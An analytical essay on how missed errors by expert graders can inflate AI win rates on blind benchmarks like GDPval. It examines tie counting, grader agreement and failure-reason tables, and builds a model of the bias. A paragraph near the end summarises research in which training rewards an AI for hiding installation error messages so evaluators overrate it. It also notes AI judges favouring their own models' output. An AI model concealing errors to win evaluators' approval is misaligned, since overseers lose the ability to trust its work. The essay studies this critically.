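# How undetected errors inflate AI win rates against human professionals

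## How blind comparisons turn AI and human work into a win rate

A blind comparison measures an AI system against people who do a job for a living. An expert in the occupation, called the grader, receives two finished pieces of work, called deliverables, on the same assignment. One is from a person and the other is from an AI system, with nothing on either to show which is which, and the grader decides which is better. The win rate is the share of comparisons, over many assignments, in which the grader prefers the AI deliverable.

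Suppose the assignment is a store's annual budget. The person's spreadsheet is plain, with twelve rows of monthly costs and a correct total. The AI's spreadsheet has a summary page, charts and consistent colours, but the formula for its total leaves out December. The grader reads both files and checks that each has the parts the assignment asked for, but doesn't add up the costs, and picks the second file because it is clearer. This counts as a win for the AI, just as it would if the total were right. If the grader had noticed the missing month, they would probably have picked the person's spreadsheet. How far such errors shift a published win rate depends on how many each side makes and how many the graders catch.

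### The tasks, the deliverables and the graders

One prominent test of this kind is *GDPval*, which OpenAI released in September 2025. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) chose 44 occupations, including software developers, lawyers, registered nurses and concierges, from the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US gross domestic product. In each sector they took the occupations, usually five, with the largest total pay among those whose work is mostly digital. The full set has 1,320 tasks, thirty per occupation. OpenAI made 220 of these public, five per occupation, and the headline results come from this public subset.

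Working professionals wrote the tasks from their own experience. Each writer needed at least four years in the occupation, and the average was fourteen. A task consists of a request, often with reference files such as data sheets or drawings, and a deliverable that answers it. The human work in each comparison is therefore the task writer's own, as Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Can Already Do Some Work Tasks* also explained. Reviewers went over every task at least three times, five times on average, and the writers revised between rounds. Patwardhan and colleagues list review stages that checked whether a task met the project's requirements, represented the occupation and gave another professional enough context to complete it. They do not list an audit of the human deliverable, meaning a separate, slower check that its contents are correct.

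The models then attempted the same requests. Each model produced three deliverables per task, and three different graders judged each one. That makes nine comparisons per task for each model, or 1,980 per model across the public subset. All nine comparisons on a task use the same human deliverable, so the 1,980 comparisons include only 220 pieces of human work. If a task writer made a mistake, it appears in all nine comparisons for that task.

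A grader from the relevant occupation sees the request, the reference files and the unlabelled deliverables, ranks the deliverables by how well they fulfil the request, and writes a justification. The result is a win for the AI if the grader rates its deliverable better than the human one, a tie if the grader rates them equally good, and a loss if the grader rates the human one better. Patwardhan and colleagues also built an experimental automated grader, for which they describe a rubric (a list of points to check, written by experts). They mention no rubric for the human graders, who seem to have worked from the request, the files and their own knowledge of the job.

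Each of the 220 tasks took an average of 404 minutes to do, according to the task writers' own estimates, which other experts in the occupation reviewed and corrected. Monitoring software recorded an average of 109 minutes the first time a grader met a given task, about 27% of the time the work itself took. The 404 is a rough figure (a table in the same paper lists a mean of 9.49 hours and a median of 5 for the same tasks), but the proportion is still informative. In 109 minutes a grader can read both deliverables carefully and test some of their contents, but rebuilding the analysis from the reference files would take most of a working day.

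### What blinding leaves visible

Patwardhan and colleagues removed model names from the deliverables' filenames but left style and content unchanged, and they concede that graders may have been able to tell where some of the work came from. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Anthropic's Claude frequently wrote in the first person, and xAI's Grok occasionally referred to itself as Grok.

Formatting faults could also have revealed which work was the AI's. Before the authors changed their instructions to GPT-5, OpenAI's main model at the time, more than half of the PDF files it produced contained stray black squares, which few human professionals would send to a client. The authors do not report how often graders guessed correctly, so the size and direction of any effect on the scores are unknown. A grader who recognises AI work might check it more carefully for invented facts, or might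 trust its arithmetic more than a person's. Either habit would make graders catch a different share of the errors in AI work than in human work.

### The scores, and which of them count ties

In the first results, Claude Opus 4.1 did best, with graders rating 47.6% of its deliverables as better than or as good as the human ones. This is a win-or-tie rate, and Axios' *Bots are elbowing out humans in skill at office work* (2025) reported it as one. TechRadar's *Claude just beat GPT-5, Gemini, and Grok in real-world job tasks* described the same 47.6% as the share of times the AI did better than an expert, which counts every tie as a win. Patwardhan and colleagues also made a mistake in the first version of their paper, which said models matched or beat the experts in "just over half the tasks". They changed the phrase to "just under half" in the version for ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference.

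GPT-5 came second, with a score reported variously as 38.8%, 39.0% and 40.6%. All three figures include ties. The clearest evidence is in the appendix to *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (2025), OpenAI's December announcement of a later model, which gives GPT-5 38.8% wins or ties and 35.5% clear wins. The 39.0% comes from a table on speed and cost in the original paper, in a column headed "win rate", which Patwardhan and colleagues define as how often the grader rates the model's deliverable better. The column almost certainly includes ties despite that definition, because a strict win rate would have been near 35.5%.

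The 40.6% comes from press coverage at launch. Storyboard18's *OpenAI claims GPT-5 performance nears human experts across key industries* (2025) reported it as the share of tasks where GPT-5, set to reason at length, was better than or on par with the experts. The press figure for an older model, GPT-4o, is also a little high. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI says GPT 5 stacks up to humans*, which carried a report by the news site TechCrunch, gave 13.7% wins and ties, while the paper's cost table gives 12.5%. If the press figures came from an earlier version of the grading data, that would explain both gaps.

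The choice of measure hardly matters for GPT-5, because ties were rare, but it matters a lot for its successor. The table below uses OpenAI's December figures, with ties and losses worked out by subtraction.

| Model | Clear wins | Ties | Losses | Win-or-tie rate | OpenAI's "no ties" figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 35.5% | 3.3% | 61.2% | 38.8% | 37.1% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 49.8% | 21.1% | 29.1% | 70.9% | 61.0% |
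| GPT-5.2 Pro | 60.0% | 14.1% | 25.9% | 74.1% | 67.6% |

OpenAI led its announcement with the 70.9% and wrote that GPT-5.2 Thinking "beats or ties top industry professionals" in that share of comparisons. The model clearly won just under half of all comparisons. That was still far more than it lost, so the claim that it performs at or above expert level on this test does not depend on the ties. But the win-or-tie rate rose by 32.1 points between GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 Thinking, and additional ties made up 17.8 of those points. OpenAI does not define the "no ties" figure. The label suggests that graders had to choose a side, and the numbers are within a point of the result if each tie counts as half a win for the AI.

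Ties can hide missed errors. A grader may declare a tie because the two deliverables are equally good, or because the grader didn't find a meaningful difference between them. In the second case, the AI deliverable may contain a wrong total that would have turned the tie into a loss for the AI if the grader had noticed it.

Later scores went higher. The authors' conference poster for *GDPval* has the top model at roughly 74% wins and ties. The text of the poster does not name that model, but the number matches GPT-5.2 Pro's 74.1%. (The ICLR paper itself still has 47.6% as the best result.) In April 2026 OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) brought a further set, all of them win-or-tie rates:

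| Model | Developer | Win-or-tie rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI | 83.0% |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | OpenAI | 82.3% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | OpenAI | 82.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Anthropic | 80.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google | 67.3% |

This time OpenAI published no separate figure for clear wins, so the announcement doesn't show how much of the rise since December came from ties. In December, OpenAI credited its headline score to expert human judges, but the April announcement doesn't identify the graders. Epoch AI, a research group that republishes the scores from GDPval's public leaderboard, shows the stricter win rate by default and offers wins plus ties as an alternative, which seems the better practice.

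OpenAI published no GDPval score when it launched GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model, in September 2026. The "Professional" table in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* covers office automation, computer-aided design and web research, among other things, but neither the table nor the rest of the announcement mentions GDPval. EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026) pointed out the omission in October.

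### How often graders agree with one another

Three graders judged each AI deliverable, so Patwardhan and colleagues could measure how consistent the verdicts were. They score a verdict 1 if the grader prefers the AI deliverable, 0.5 for a tie and 0 if the grader prefers the human one. For two graders with scores H₁ and H₂ on the same deliverable, agreement is

A = 1 − |H₁ − H₂|

A pair of graders scores 1 if both give the same verdict, 0.5 if one gives a win and the other a tie, and 0 if one gives a win and the other a loss. The authors average these scores over every pair of graders for a deliverable, then over all deliverables with at least two graders. The result is 70.8%, which they round to 71%.

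The 71% measures how often graders agreed with one another, not how often they were right. If no grader had ever declared a tie, each trio would be either unanimous, with an agreement of 1, or split two to one, with an agreement of one third (one matching pair out of three). An average of 70.8% would then mean that about 56% of trios were unanimous and about 44% were split. The real data include ties, so the true shares differ somewhat, but on a large part of these deliverables one competent professional preferred the AI's work and another preferred the person's. When other experts later re-rated a sample of GPT-5's losses for severity, they judged the model's work to be better after all in 23% of their ratings.

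Two graders choosing at random would agree half the time, so 71% agreement is well above chance for a model that wins about half its comparisons. It is less impressive for a weak model. GPT-4o had a win-or-tie rate of 12.5%, and two graders giving random verdicts in that proportion would agree about 78% of the time, because both would usually pick the human. Patwardhan and colleagues found that agreement was highest for the less capable models, whose work is easier to tell from a person's and seldom preferred, so it must have been lower for the strong models, whose scores attract the most attention.

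OpenAI built the automated grader on GPT-5. It agreed with human graders 65.7% of the time, calculated with the same formula. It agreed less often on work by OpenAI's more capable models, which fits other evidence that models favour their own output. The authors still recommend human experts as the main grading method.

High agreement among graders would not show that the work was correct. If three graders look at the budget spreadsheet and none of them adds up the column, they can agree perfectly while all missing an error in the total.

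### What a win records

A win means that one expert preferred the AI's deliverable after spending an hour or two with the files. Correctness affects that preference only as far as the grader checks it. The authors say graders also often weigh qualities such as structure, style, format, aesthetics and relevance. They consider this subjectivity an advantage of the benchmark because it makes the tasks a useful test of automated graders. Graders can reasonably weigh these qualities, since a client who receives an unreadable slide deck has reason to complain even if every number in it is right.

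Presentation clearly counts for something, though how much is harder to say. The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* found that Claude Opus 4.1 reached 48% on PowerPoint files, 46% on PDFs and 45% on Excel files, well above its results on plain text. GPT-5 showed the same pattern. The site suggested that neat formatting may earn points even where the content is no better. The paper gives another explanation, that plain text is used in different occupations and for different kinds of task than slides and spreadsheets, so the formats can't be compared cleanly.

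Patwardhan and colleagues changed GPT-5's instructions and raised its win rate by 5 percentage points. They describe the new prompt as encouraging the model to check its work for correctness as well as layout, but the version they print is nearly all about layout: fonts that display on any computer, charts large enough to read, and an instruction to turn each page into an image and look for cut-off text. At the same time, they had the model make four attempts and let GPT-5 pick the best, which may account for part of the gain. Even so, it looks as though a model can raise its win rate by some points without getting more of its figures right.

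A win also shows only that the grader preferred one deliverable to the other, so there can be a winner even when both are flawed. A grader can praise work despite finding errors in it. In the GPT-5.2 announcement, OpenAI quoted a GDPval judge who thought one output looked like the product of "a professional company with staff" but added that one of its two deliverables still had "some minor errors to correct". The scoring doesn't record errors separately, whether the judge saw and forgave them or nobody saw them.

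Graders can also miss a task writer's mistakes in the human deliverable. When they do, the AI may lose a comparison it should have won, which would make its win rate too low. Missed errors can therefore make a published score too high or too low, and readers can't tell which from a high score alone.

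## What it means for a grader to miss an error

A grader misses an error when a deliverable contains something wrong, the grader gives a verdict without noticing it, and noticing it would have made the grader prefer the other deliverable. An error that meets the last condition is a decisive error. For example, the budget that leaves out December contains a decisive error if the grader would switch to the person's spreadsheet after noticing that the total is wrong.

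Whether an error is decisive depends on the competing submission. A budget with the wrong total will usually lose to a correct one, but it may not lose to a budget for the wrong store. Missing a decisive error doesn't always change the result, because a grader who already prefers the person's spreadsheet will reject the AI's version whether or not they notice the error.

The definition depends on what the grader would have done, which a recorded verdict can't show. The obvious way to find out is to show the grader the error and ask again. *VariErr NLI* (2024) describes a similar procedure for a language task in which people judge whether one sentence follows from another. Four annotators chose labels and explained them, then judged in a second round whether each explanation, including their own, was valid. A label counts as a mistake only if the people who chose it reject all their own explanations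 for it. If they stand by it, it counts as a real difference of opinion, even when the other annotators object.

### What else could explain the same verdict

A grader who prefers the AI's budget produces the same data point whatever the reason. The answers to a second question would differ:

| What happened the first time | What the grader does when shown the error |
|---|---|
| Missed a decisive error | Admits not having seen it and switches |
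| Missed a minor error | Admits not having seen it and keeps the verdict |
| Saw the error, but other merits outweighed it | Already knew, and keeps the verdict |
| Disagrees about quality | Doesn't accept that it is an error, or that it matters, and keeps the verdict |
| Voted carelessly | Can't explain the first verdict, and may go either way |

Peer review offers a clear case of errors that graders saw and outweighed. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, had 45 scientists rate 2,960 separate criticisms from human and AI reviews of 82 papers in Nature-family journals. Only after marking each criticism of a paper as correct or incorrect did the scientists judge the reviews as wholes. They marked 86.2% of GPT-5.2's criticisms as correct, against 92.3% for the best human reviewer of each paper. Yet in 48.6% of their overall judgments they rated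 GPT-5.2's review as good as or better than that human's, and its correct criticisms were more often about something important. These scientists had just marked the mistakes themselves, so their favourable verdicts can't be put down to overlooking them. (The gap in correctness is per criticism. The human reviews were much longer and may have contained more wrong points in total.)

How heavily a grader counts a visible error depends on whose interests the grader has in mind, so the same error could decide a comparison under one set of instructions but not under another. A client who must send a budget to a bank tomorrow will care more about whether the total is right than someone judging general craftsmanship. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026), a review for Epoch AI, points out that OpenAI hasn't explained what it does to make GDPval's graders judge as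 paying customers would and not by superficial qualities. In the Remote Labor Index, a benchmark of freelance projects that the review also covers, evaluators are instructed to take the view of a reasonable client.

Honest disagreement is harder to separate from missed errors, because both lower the agreement between graders. The direction of the disagreement can help distinguish them. In *Beyond Majority Vote*, Cecil and Freedman (2026) had annotators check chatbot answers to medical questions section by section, then had medical experts rule on 834 sections that showed some sign of an error or a dispute. In about 70% of the resulting comparisons, the annotator had passed a section that the expert considered wrong. The reverse happened in under 3%. Differences of opinion ought to run both ways, so this imbalance suggests that the annotators were mostly missing errors.

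How the sections were selected exaggerates the split, though. GPT-5 alone had flagged 389 of the 834 sections, so the annotators had passed all 389, and the experts read the comments of whoever had flagged each section. But some disagreement was real, since two medical experts who ruled on the same section reached different conclusions 19% of the time.

Careless votes are a known problem on public websites where unpaid visitors compare chatbots. *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots* (2024) distinguishes these apathetic votes from arbitrary ones, cast by people who tried but couldn't choose between two similar answers, and warns that the two often look identical in the data. It suggests asking voters for written reasons. GDPval's graders did write reasons, and OpenAI paid its contributors at least $40 an hour, monitored how long they took and had reviewers flag low-effort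 submissions, so carelessness is probably a small part of the problem there. Random votes pull a win rate towards one half because they favour neither side, whereas a missed error helps whichever side made it.

Asking graders again after pointing out an error may overstate how many errors were decisive, because an error looks larger when somebody points it out than it does on page 30 of a report. People can also recognise an error and change nothing. In *EduPanel* (2026), a study of an AI judge for teaching videos, experts agreed much less with the judge's output where the researchers had planted errors in it. But they revised their own ratings about as often after planted errors (21%) as after correct output (17%). They were rating the videos, not the judge's output, so leaving their ratings alone was often sensible. Still, a study of missed errors should record separately whether the grader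 saw the error and whether the verdict changed.

### Wrong figures and real figures in the wrong place

Surge AI, a company that sells training data and benchmarks, describes a task in which an insurance claims handler needs to know whether a house has hail damage and whether a particular storm caused it. The file contains the policyholder's photos and a map of the storm's path. According to Surge AI, the models placed the house inside the hail zone when the map showed it outside, missed hail damage visible in the photos, and put their conclusions in a "clean, confident, and completely wrong table". This easily fits the definition, since few claims handlers would still want the table after seeing the map. A grader could find the location mistake in a minute by checking the map, but nothing in the table would prompt them to check.

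A number that appears in the source but describes something else is harder to catch. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) studies this kind of error in papers written by AI agents. The papers come from a benchmark called *Into the Unknown*, in which nine agents each wrote follow-up papers to fifteen recent scientific papers. The benchmark releases each agent's working files, so readers can check whether a number in a paper came from the experiment the paper describes.

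Annotators checked 256 numbers from 18 of the 135 submissions. For each number, an annotator saw the passage and the three closest matches in the agent's result files, and could look through the other files too. Forty-five of the numbers were not results (most were settings). Of the remaining 211, annotators traced 158 to the right result. Another 47 appeared in the files but belonged to a different experiment, model or statistic, and 6 had no source in the files. So 47 of the 53 unsupported numbers were misattributed, or 81% after correcting for how the sample was chosen. One paper credited its proposed method with a score of 0.9992 that came from the baseline it was supposed to improve on. Another reported an overhead multiplier of 1.57, but the only match in the files was the logged duration of a step, 1.57 seconds.

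Checking whether a number appears anywhere in the files catches few errors. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues tested this check, 87% to 95% of the unsupported numbers passed. They also gave Claude Opus 5.5 the same evidence the annotators saw, and it approved 19 of the 47 misattributed numbers. To catch a misattributed number, a grader has to know which run and which statistic the sentence is about, then confirm that the number in the file belongs to both. GDPval's graders had the reference files for each task, but Patwardhan and colleagues don't mention giving them the models' working files. Without those, the graders would have had to repeat the AI's calculations to check the results.

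Not all 47 would be decisive. Crediting a baseline's score to the new method undermines a paper's main claim, while reporting a single run's result as the average of three may change the figure very little. The sample is also small and comes from one benchmark, and both annotators were members of the research team. When the main annotator relabelled 20 claims without seeing the earlier labels, a quarter of the labels changed, all towards misattribution, so the count may be slightly low. *DeepFact* (2026) also suggests that this kind of checking is hard for people. Experts who checked claims from AI-written research reports unaided were right 60.8% of the time, despite being confident.

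### The missing deadline

A deliverable can omit something the client needs even if every sentence in it is true. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* (2026), a family of benchmarks built on professional assignments, includes a tax case about a client, Anna, who wants to sell her condo. She moved out in August 2024 and asks whether closing in October 2026 or January 2027 would be better for tax. The AI agent correctly answered that either date would satisfy the residence requirement for a valuable tax break, but it didn't tell her that she would lose the break if the sale was delayed past August 2027.

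The IRS's *Sale of residence* gives the rule. A seller can exclude up to $250,000 of gain from income if they owned the home and lived in it as their main home for at least two of the five years ending on the day of the sale. The five-year window moves with the sale date, so each month of delay removes a month of residence from the count. If Anna had lived there continuously since at least October 2021, the figures are as follows:

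| Sale date | Start of five-year window | Months she lived there in the window | Meets the two-year test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2026 | October 2021 | 34 | Yes |
| January 2027 | January 2022 | 31 | Yes |
| End of August 2027 | End of August 2022 | 24 | Just |
| October 2027 | October 2022 | 22 | No |

To notice the gap, a grader would need to know that the window moves, find the move-out date in Anna's records and count forward to the month she stops qualifying. They would also have to think of doing this, even though she asked about only two dates, both safe. Checking each of the agent's statements, however carefully, would turn up nothing wrong. *From Process to Evidence* (Williams, 2026) makes the same point about legal drafting. A lawyer can check a false citation against the record but can find a missing authority only by redoing the research, because nothing in a document points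 to what it lacks.

A blind comparison can help a grader notice an omission, because the other deliverable may contain the missing item. OpenAI's Astra missed the deadline in all five of its attempts, and Anthropic's Opus found it in all five. A grader comparing one attempt from each would read about the deadline in Opus's answer and could then see that Astra's lacked it, but might still take it for a helpful extra rather than something the client needed. If both deliverables leave the deadline out, comparing them doesn't reveal the omission. Surge AI could score the omission because tax experts had worked through each case and written the grading criteria beforehand.

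Surge AI thinks an adviser should raise important issues the client doesn't know to ask about, which seems right when the tax on up to $250,000 of gain is at stake. Some professionals might still say the agent made no error, since it answered the question Anna asked. A count of omissions always depends on someone's view of what should have been included. *One note in three* (2026), a study of AI tools that write up medical consultations, looked at earlier audits in which omissions made up 54% to 86% of all errors. None of those audits reported how much the reviewers' own standards affected the counts, so nobody can tell how much of the spread came from the tools. A study of missed errors needs to set its standard before anyone compares the deliverables.

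Anna's deadline also raises the question of errors that do no harm until later. If she closes in January 2027, the omission does her no harm. A plainer example is a budget in which the AI typed the annual total as a fixed number instead of a formula. This year's total is right, but when someone updates the monthly costs next year, the total won't change. It makes sense to judge such an error by how the client could reasonably be expected to use the work. The fixed total is decisive for most graders if the client asked for a budget template, but probably not if the client asked for a single figure to read out at a meeting. Brand and Burnham observe that GDPval's tasks are self-contained and cut off from the wider business, so its graders have little reason to think about next year.

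### What GDPval's table of failure reasons counts

Patwardhan and colleagues published a table of the reasons models lost to professionals, and concluded from it that "factual errors are relatively rare across all models". To build the table, they read the justifications graders wrote when choosing between deliverables, then had an AI model sort them into categories. The percentages are shares of all samples, and the bottom row totals each column.

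| Reason | Claude Opus 4.1 | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual errors | 2.68% | 2.22% | 3.43% | 3.18% |
| Requested deliverables missing | 1.77% | 1.36% | 7.78% | 6.01% |
| Required content missing | 3.79% | 5.40% | 8.23% | 8.23% |
| Required visuals missing | 2.42% | 2.47% | 3.23% | 3.43% |
| Wrong format | 0.56% | 0.81% | 4.19% | 4.90% |
| Unusable files | 0.96% | 0.81% | 1.36% | 0.86% |
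| Broken formatting | 2.58% | 5.05% | 4.65% | 8.18% |
| Sum | 14.8% | 18.1% | 32.9% | 34.8% |

The "samples" appear to be individual gradings. GPT-5's 2.22% is exactly 44 out of 1,980, the number of comparisons per model, and no whole number out of its 660 deliverables gives that figure. So the top row seems to show how often a grader's written reasons mentioned a factual error. For an error to get that far, it had to be in the deliverable, the grader had to notice it, and the grader had to think it worth writing down. Leaving aside false alarms and sorting mistakes,

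share in the table = share with an error × share noticed × share of those mentioned

If graders noticed and mentioned nine in ten of the deliverables with factual errors, GPT-5's 2.22% would mean that about 2.5% of its deliverables contained one, or about 22% if graders did so for only one in ten. The table is equally consistent with both figures, and the paper includes no separate check of the deliverables that would show which is closer.

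Graders are also more likely to miss factual errors than the other reasons a deliverable loses. A grader can see that a file is missing by opening the folder, but has to add up the figures to find a wrong total. Once the missing file has settled the comparison, the grader has little reason to keep checking the arithmetic, so any factual errors in that deliverable go uncounted.

Even among losses, the table gives no reason for most. Claude Opus 4.1 lost 52.4% of its comparisons, but the reasons listed for it add up to only 14.8% of gradings, so at most about 28% of its losses can have a reason in the table. For GPT-5, the figure is about 30%. The paper doesn't explain the rest. In many of them, the human's work may simply have been better, but some could involve errors that the grader noticed and described too vaguely to be sorted.

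Formatting faults are easy to see, so they provide a rough test of whether graders mention the faults in a file. Besides the black squares in over half of GPT-5's PDFs, Patwardhan and colleagues found egregious formatting errors in 86% of its PowerPoint files before they changed its instructions. The table lists broken formatting in 5.05% of GPT-5's gradings. If the table covers the same outputs and graders mentioned every black square, PDFs could make up no more than about a tenth of GPT-5's deliverables, even if none of its slides were faulty. The paper doesn't give the mix of file types, so this isn't proof, but graders seem to have often left even obvious faults out of their reasons.

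For Claude Opus 4.1, the strongest model in the test, factual errors were the second most common of the seven reasons, behind missing content. The table has no column for the professionals' work, so it can't show whether the models made factual errors more or less often than the professionals did.

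## A model of how missed errors change a win rate

Calculating how far missed errors shift a win rate requires knowing how often each side's work contains a decisive error and how often graders notice it. GDPval's published tables give neither number for either side, but a short formula can show how the numbers would combine and whether they would raise or lower the win rate. The inputs in this section are illustrative values chosen to keep the arithmetic simple, not estimates for any AI system or profession. The next section covers evidence on the real values.

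### Four possible cases

Let a be the probability that an AI deliverable contains a decisive error, and h the probability that a human one does. Graders notice these errors at detection rates d_A and d_H. A grader therefore sees a decisive error in the AI deliverable with probability α = a·d_A, and in the human deliverable with probability η = h·d_H.

A grader who sees an error only in the person's budget picks the AI's, and one who sees an error only in the AI's budget picks the person's. Both follow from the definition of a decisive error. If the grader sees no error, or sees one in each budget, the choice depends on everything else, such as clarity and layout. The grader then picks the AI deliverable with probability s, the underlying preference. Leaving ties aside for now, and treating errors in the two deliverables as independent, the win rate is

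W = η(1 − α) + s[(1 − α)(1 − η) + αη]

The first term covers comparisons in which the grader sees an error only in the human work. The square bracket covers those with no visible error or one on each side. Setting both detection rates to 1 turns α into a and η into h, which gives the full-detection win rate:

W_full = h(1 − a) + s[(1 − a)(1 − h) + ah]

Suppose 20% of AI deliverables and 10% of human ones contain a decisive error. Graders notice 40% of the AI errors and 70% of the human errors, and they prefer the AI's work 60% of the time when errors don't decide the comparison. The share of deliverables with a noticed decisive error is then α = 0.20 × 0.4 = 0.08 for the AI and η = 0.10 × 0.7 = 0.07 for the humans.

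| Where the grader sees a decisive error | Chance that the AI wins | Share of comparisons as graded | Share with full detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human work only | 100% | 6.4% | 8.0% |
| AI work only | 0% | 7.4% | 18.0% |
| Neither | 60% | 85.6% | 72.0% |
| Both | 60% | 0.6% | 2.0% |
| **AI win rate** | | **58.1%** | **52.4%** |

The published score would be 58.1%, 5.7 points higher than if graders saw every error. Most of the gap comes from the second row, where the share of comparisons the AI loses because of a visible error falls from 18.0% to 7.4%.

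The 5.7 points are a net figure. If graders' other preferences stay the same, missed errors lead them to pick the wrong winner in about 79 of every 1,000 comparisons. The AI wins about 68 that the person would have won if graders had caught every error, and the person wins about 11 that the AI would have won. The AI's win rate therefore rises by the difference, which is 57 comparisons per 1,000, or 5.7 points.

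### When missed errors raise the score and when they lower it

Multiplying out the formula gives

W = s − sα + (1 − s)η + (2s − 1)αη

The last term is small when visible errors are uncommon. In the example it adds about a tenth of a point. Dropping it from both win rates and subtracting one from the other leaves

W − W_full ≈ s(a − α) − (1 − s)(h − η) = s·u_A − (1 − s)·u_H

Here u_A = a(1 − d_A) is the share of AI work with undetected errors, and u_H = h(1 − d_H) is the same share for human work. In the example, the approximation gives 0.6 × 0.12 − 0.4 × 0.03 = 0.060, or 6.0 points, compared with the exact 5.7. The approximation is exact when s is one half.

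The model uses the weights s and 1 − s because a missed error changes the result only if the work containing it would otherwise win. The AI's work would otherwise win in a share s of cases, and the person's work in the remaining 1 − s.

Missed errors therefore inflate the win rate, to a close approximation, when

u_A / u_H > (1 − s) / s

With s at 0.6, this happens once the AI's undetected error share exceeds two thirds of the person's. With s at 0.8, it only has to exceed a quarter of the person's, while for a weak AI with s at 0.3, it has to exceed 2.3 times the person's. The same missed errors therefore inflate the score of an AI with a high s more than that of an AI with a low s, which matters because the strongest systems attract the most interest.

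Missed errors can inflate the AI's win rate by at most u_A, because a comparison can go wrongly to the AI only if the grader missed an error in its work. If 2% of AI deliverables contain a decisive error, the inflation is at most two percentage points, even if graders miss every one of those errors.

### Why equal detection rates don't cancel out

Graders can inflate the AI's win rate even if they miss the same fraction of errors on both sides. In the example, the AI makes twice as many errors as the person, so if graders notice half of the errors in each deliverable, twice as many of the AI's errors go unnoticed. The win rate is then 56.1%, still 3.7 points too high.

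In vaccine studies, missed cases bias the comparison little when they are equally likely to be missed in both groups. *Addressing misclassification bias in vaccine effectiveness studies with an application to Covid-19* simulated studies in which some cases of disease go undetected. When detection was equally good in vaccinated and unvaccinated people and there were no false positives, the estimated odds ratio, which compares the odds of disease in the two groups, was typically only 1.01 to 1.03 times the true one. It was 1.09 times the true one when 97.5% of cases were detected among the vaccinated and 92.5% among the unvaccinated, and 0.96 times when those rates were swapped.

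Missing the same fraction of cases doesn't change a ratio, because both counts shrink in proportion. A win rate depends on how many errors go unseen on each side, and those numbers don't shrink together. *RoB-SPEO*, a tool for judging studies of how common workplace hazards are, makes a similar distinction in noting that an error rate that is the same in every group can still raise or lower an estimate of how common something is.

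When graders miss the same share of errors in AI and human work, the win rate moves towards s. If they saw no errors, every comparison would depend on the underlying preference, and the win rate would equal s. If they see half the errors, the win rate is about halfway between s and the full-detection figure. In the table below, s is 60% and both detection rates are 50%.

| Illustrative error rates | Full-detection win rate | Observed win rate | Difference |
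|---|---|---|---|
| AI 20%, human 10% | 52.4% | 56.1% | +3.7 points |
| AI 15%, human 15% | 57.5% | 58.6% | +1.2 points |
| AI 5%, human 25% | 67.3% | 63.6% | −3.7 points |

In the bottom row, the AI's win rate comes out too low instead of too high, because the person makes five times as many errors as the AI and graders miss half of them. In the middle row, both sides make errors at the same rate and graders catch them at the same rate, but the AI still gains slightly. Graders generally prefer its work, and only an error they notice overrides that preference.

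Unequal detection rates can make the gap larger or smaller. The closest published parallel, *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026), tested AI judges rather than human graders. It measured how well two judges told right answers from wrong ones, on a scale where 0 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. On biology questions, the judge Mistral Large scored 0.38 on answers from one small model, Qwen 2.5 7B, and 0.09 on answers from another, Gemma 3 12B. On mathematics questions, the two models' true accuracy differed by only 0.3 points, but the same judge's raw verdicts put them 4.6 points apart in the opposite direction. Human experts may be more consistent, but these results show that detection can depend heavily on whose work is judged.

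### Fewer errors that are harder to see

To a first approximation, the inflation depends on the AI's error rate only through u_A, the undetected error share. An AI can therefore make fewer errors and still have an equally inflated score if the remaining errors are harder to notice. Suppose the AI in the worked example improves from a 20% error rate to 15%, while the share of its errors that graders notice falls from 40% to 20%. The undetected error share stays at 12%. The observed win rate rises from 58.1% to 61.0%, and the full-detection rate rises from 52.4% to 55.3%. The AI has improved, but its observed win rate is still inflated by 5.7 points.

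If the error rate stays at 20% but the share of errors detected falls from 40% to 20%, the observed win rate rises to 60.5%, while the win rate with full detection stays the same. Someone reading only the published score would mistake this for a 2.3-point improvement.

AI errors might well become harder to see, because developers train AI systems partly on people's choices between outputs, which discourages the errors that people catch. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses this kind of training mathematically for evaluators who see only part of what the AI did. In one example, an AI installs software and can hide the error messages from a failed installation. If the evaluator isn't suspicious enough of a log with no errors, the training rewards hiding them. The paper proves that when this training favours behaviour other than the truly best behaviour, evaluators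 overrate the AI's work more than they would overrate the best behaviour, or the AI gives up real performance to avoid being underrated, or both. The proof covers a simplified setting, so it doesn't show how far any commercial system has moved in this direction.

Selection can have the same effect without any training. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues, 2026) points out that a team that tries many prompts and keeps the one an AI judge scores highest also favours errors the judge overlooks. This effect is limited because the AI's undetected error share, u_A, can't exceed its total error rate, a. Once a falls below 12%, u_A must be smaller than in the worked example.

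### Random votes behave differently

People often describe missed errors as noise in the grading, but random noise affects a win rate quite differently. If a share e of votes is flipped at random, the win rate becomes

(1 − e)W + e(1 − W) = W + e(1 − 2W)

Flipping votes at random pulls every result towards 50%. With 10% of votes flipped, a score of 80% becomes 74% and a score of 20% becomes 26%. A voter who chooses at random is still right half the time, so 20% of voters would have to choose at random to flip 10% of the votes.

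*Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots* found that replacing 10% of votes with random ones could move two of three chatbots five places on a public leaderboard, probably because neighbouring scores are close together. But missed errors can lift a losing system above 50%, which flips at the same rate in both directions can't do. With s = 0.6 again, and errors in 30% of AI deliverables and 5% of human ones, the full-detection win rate is 44.3%. If graders notice 30% of the AI's errors and all of the human's, the observed win rate is 56.7%.

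In the first worked example, graders got 79 of every 1,000 verdicts wrong. Most of the wrong verdicts favoured the AI, so its win rate rose from 52.4% with full detection to 58.1%. If the same number of verdicts had been flipped at random, the win rate would have fallen to 52.0%.

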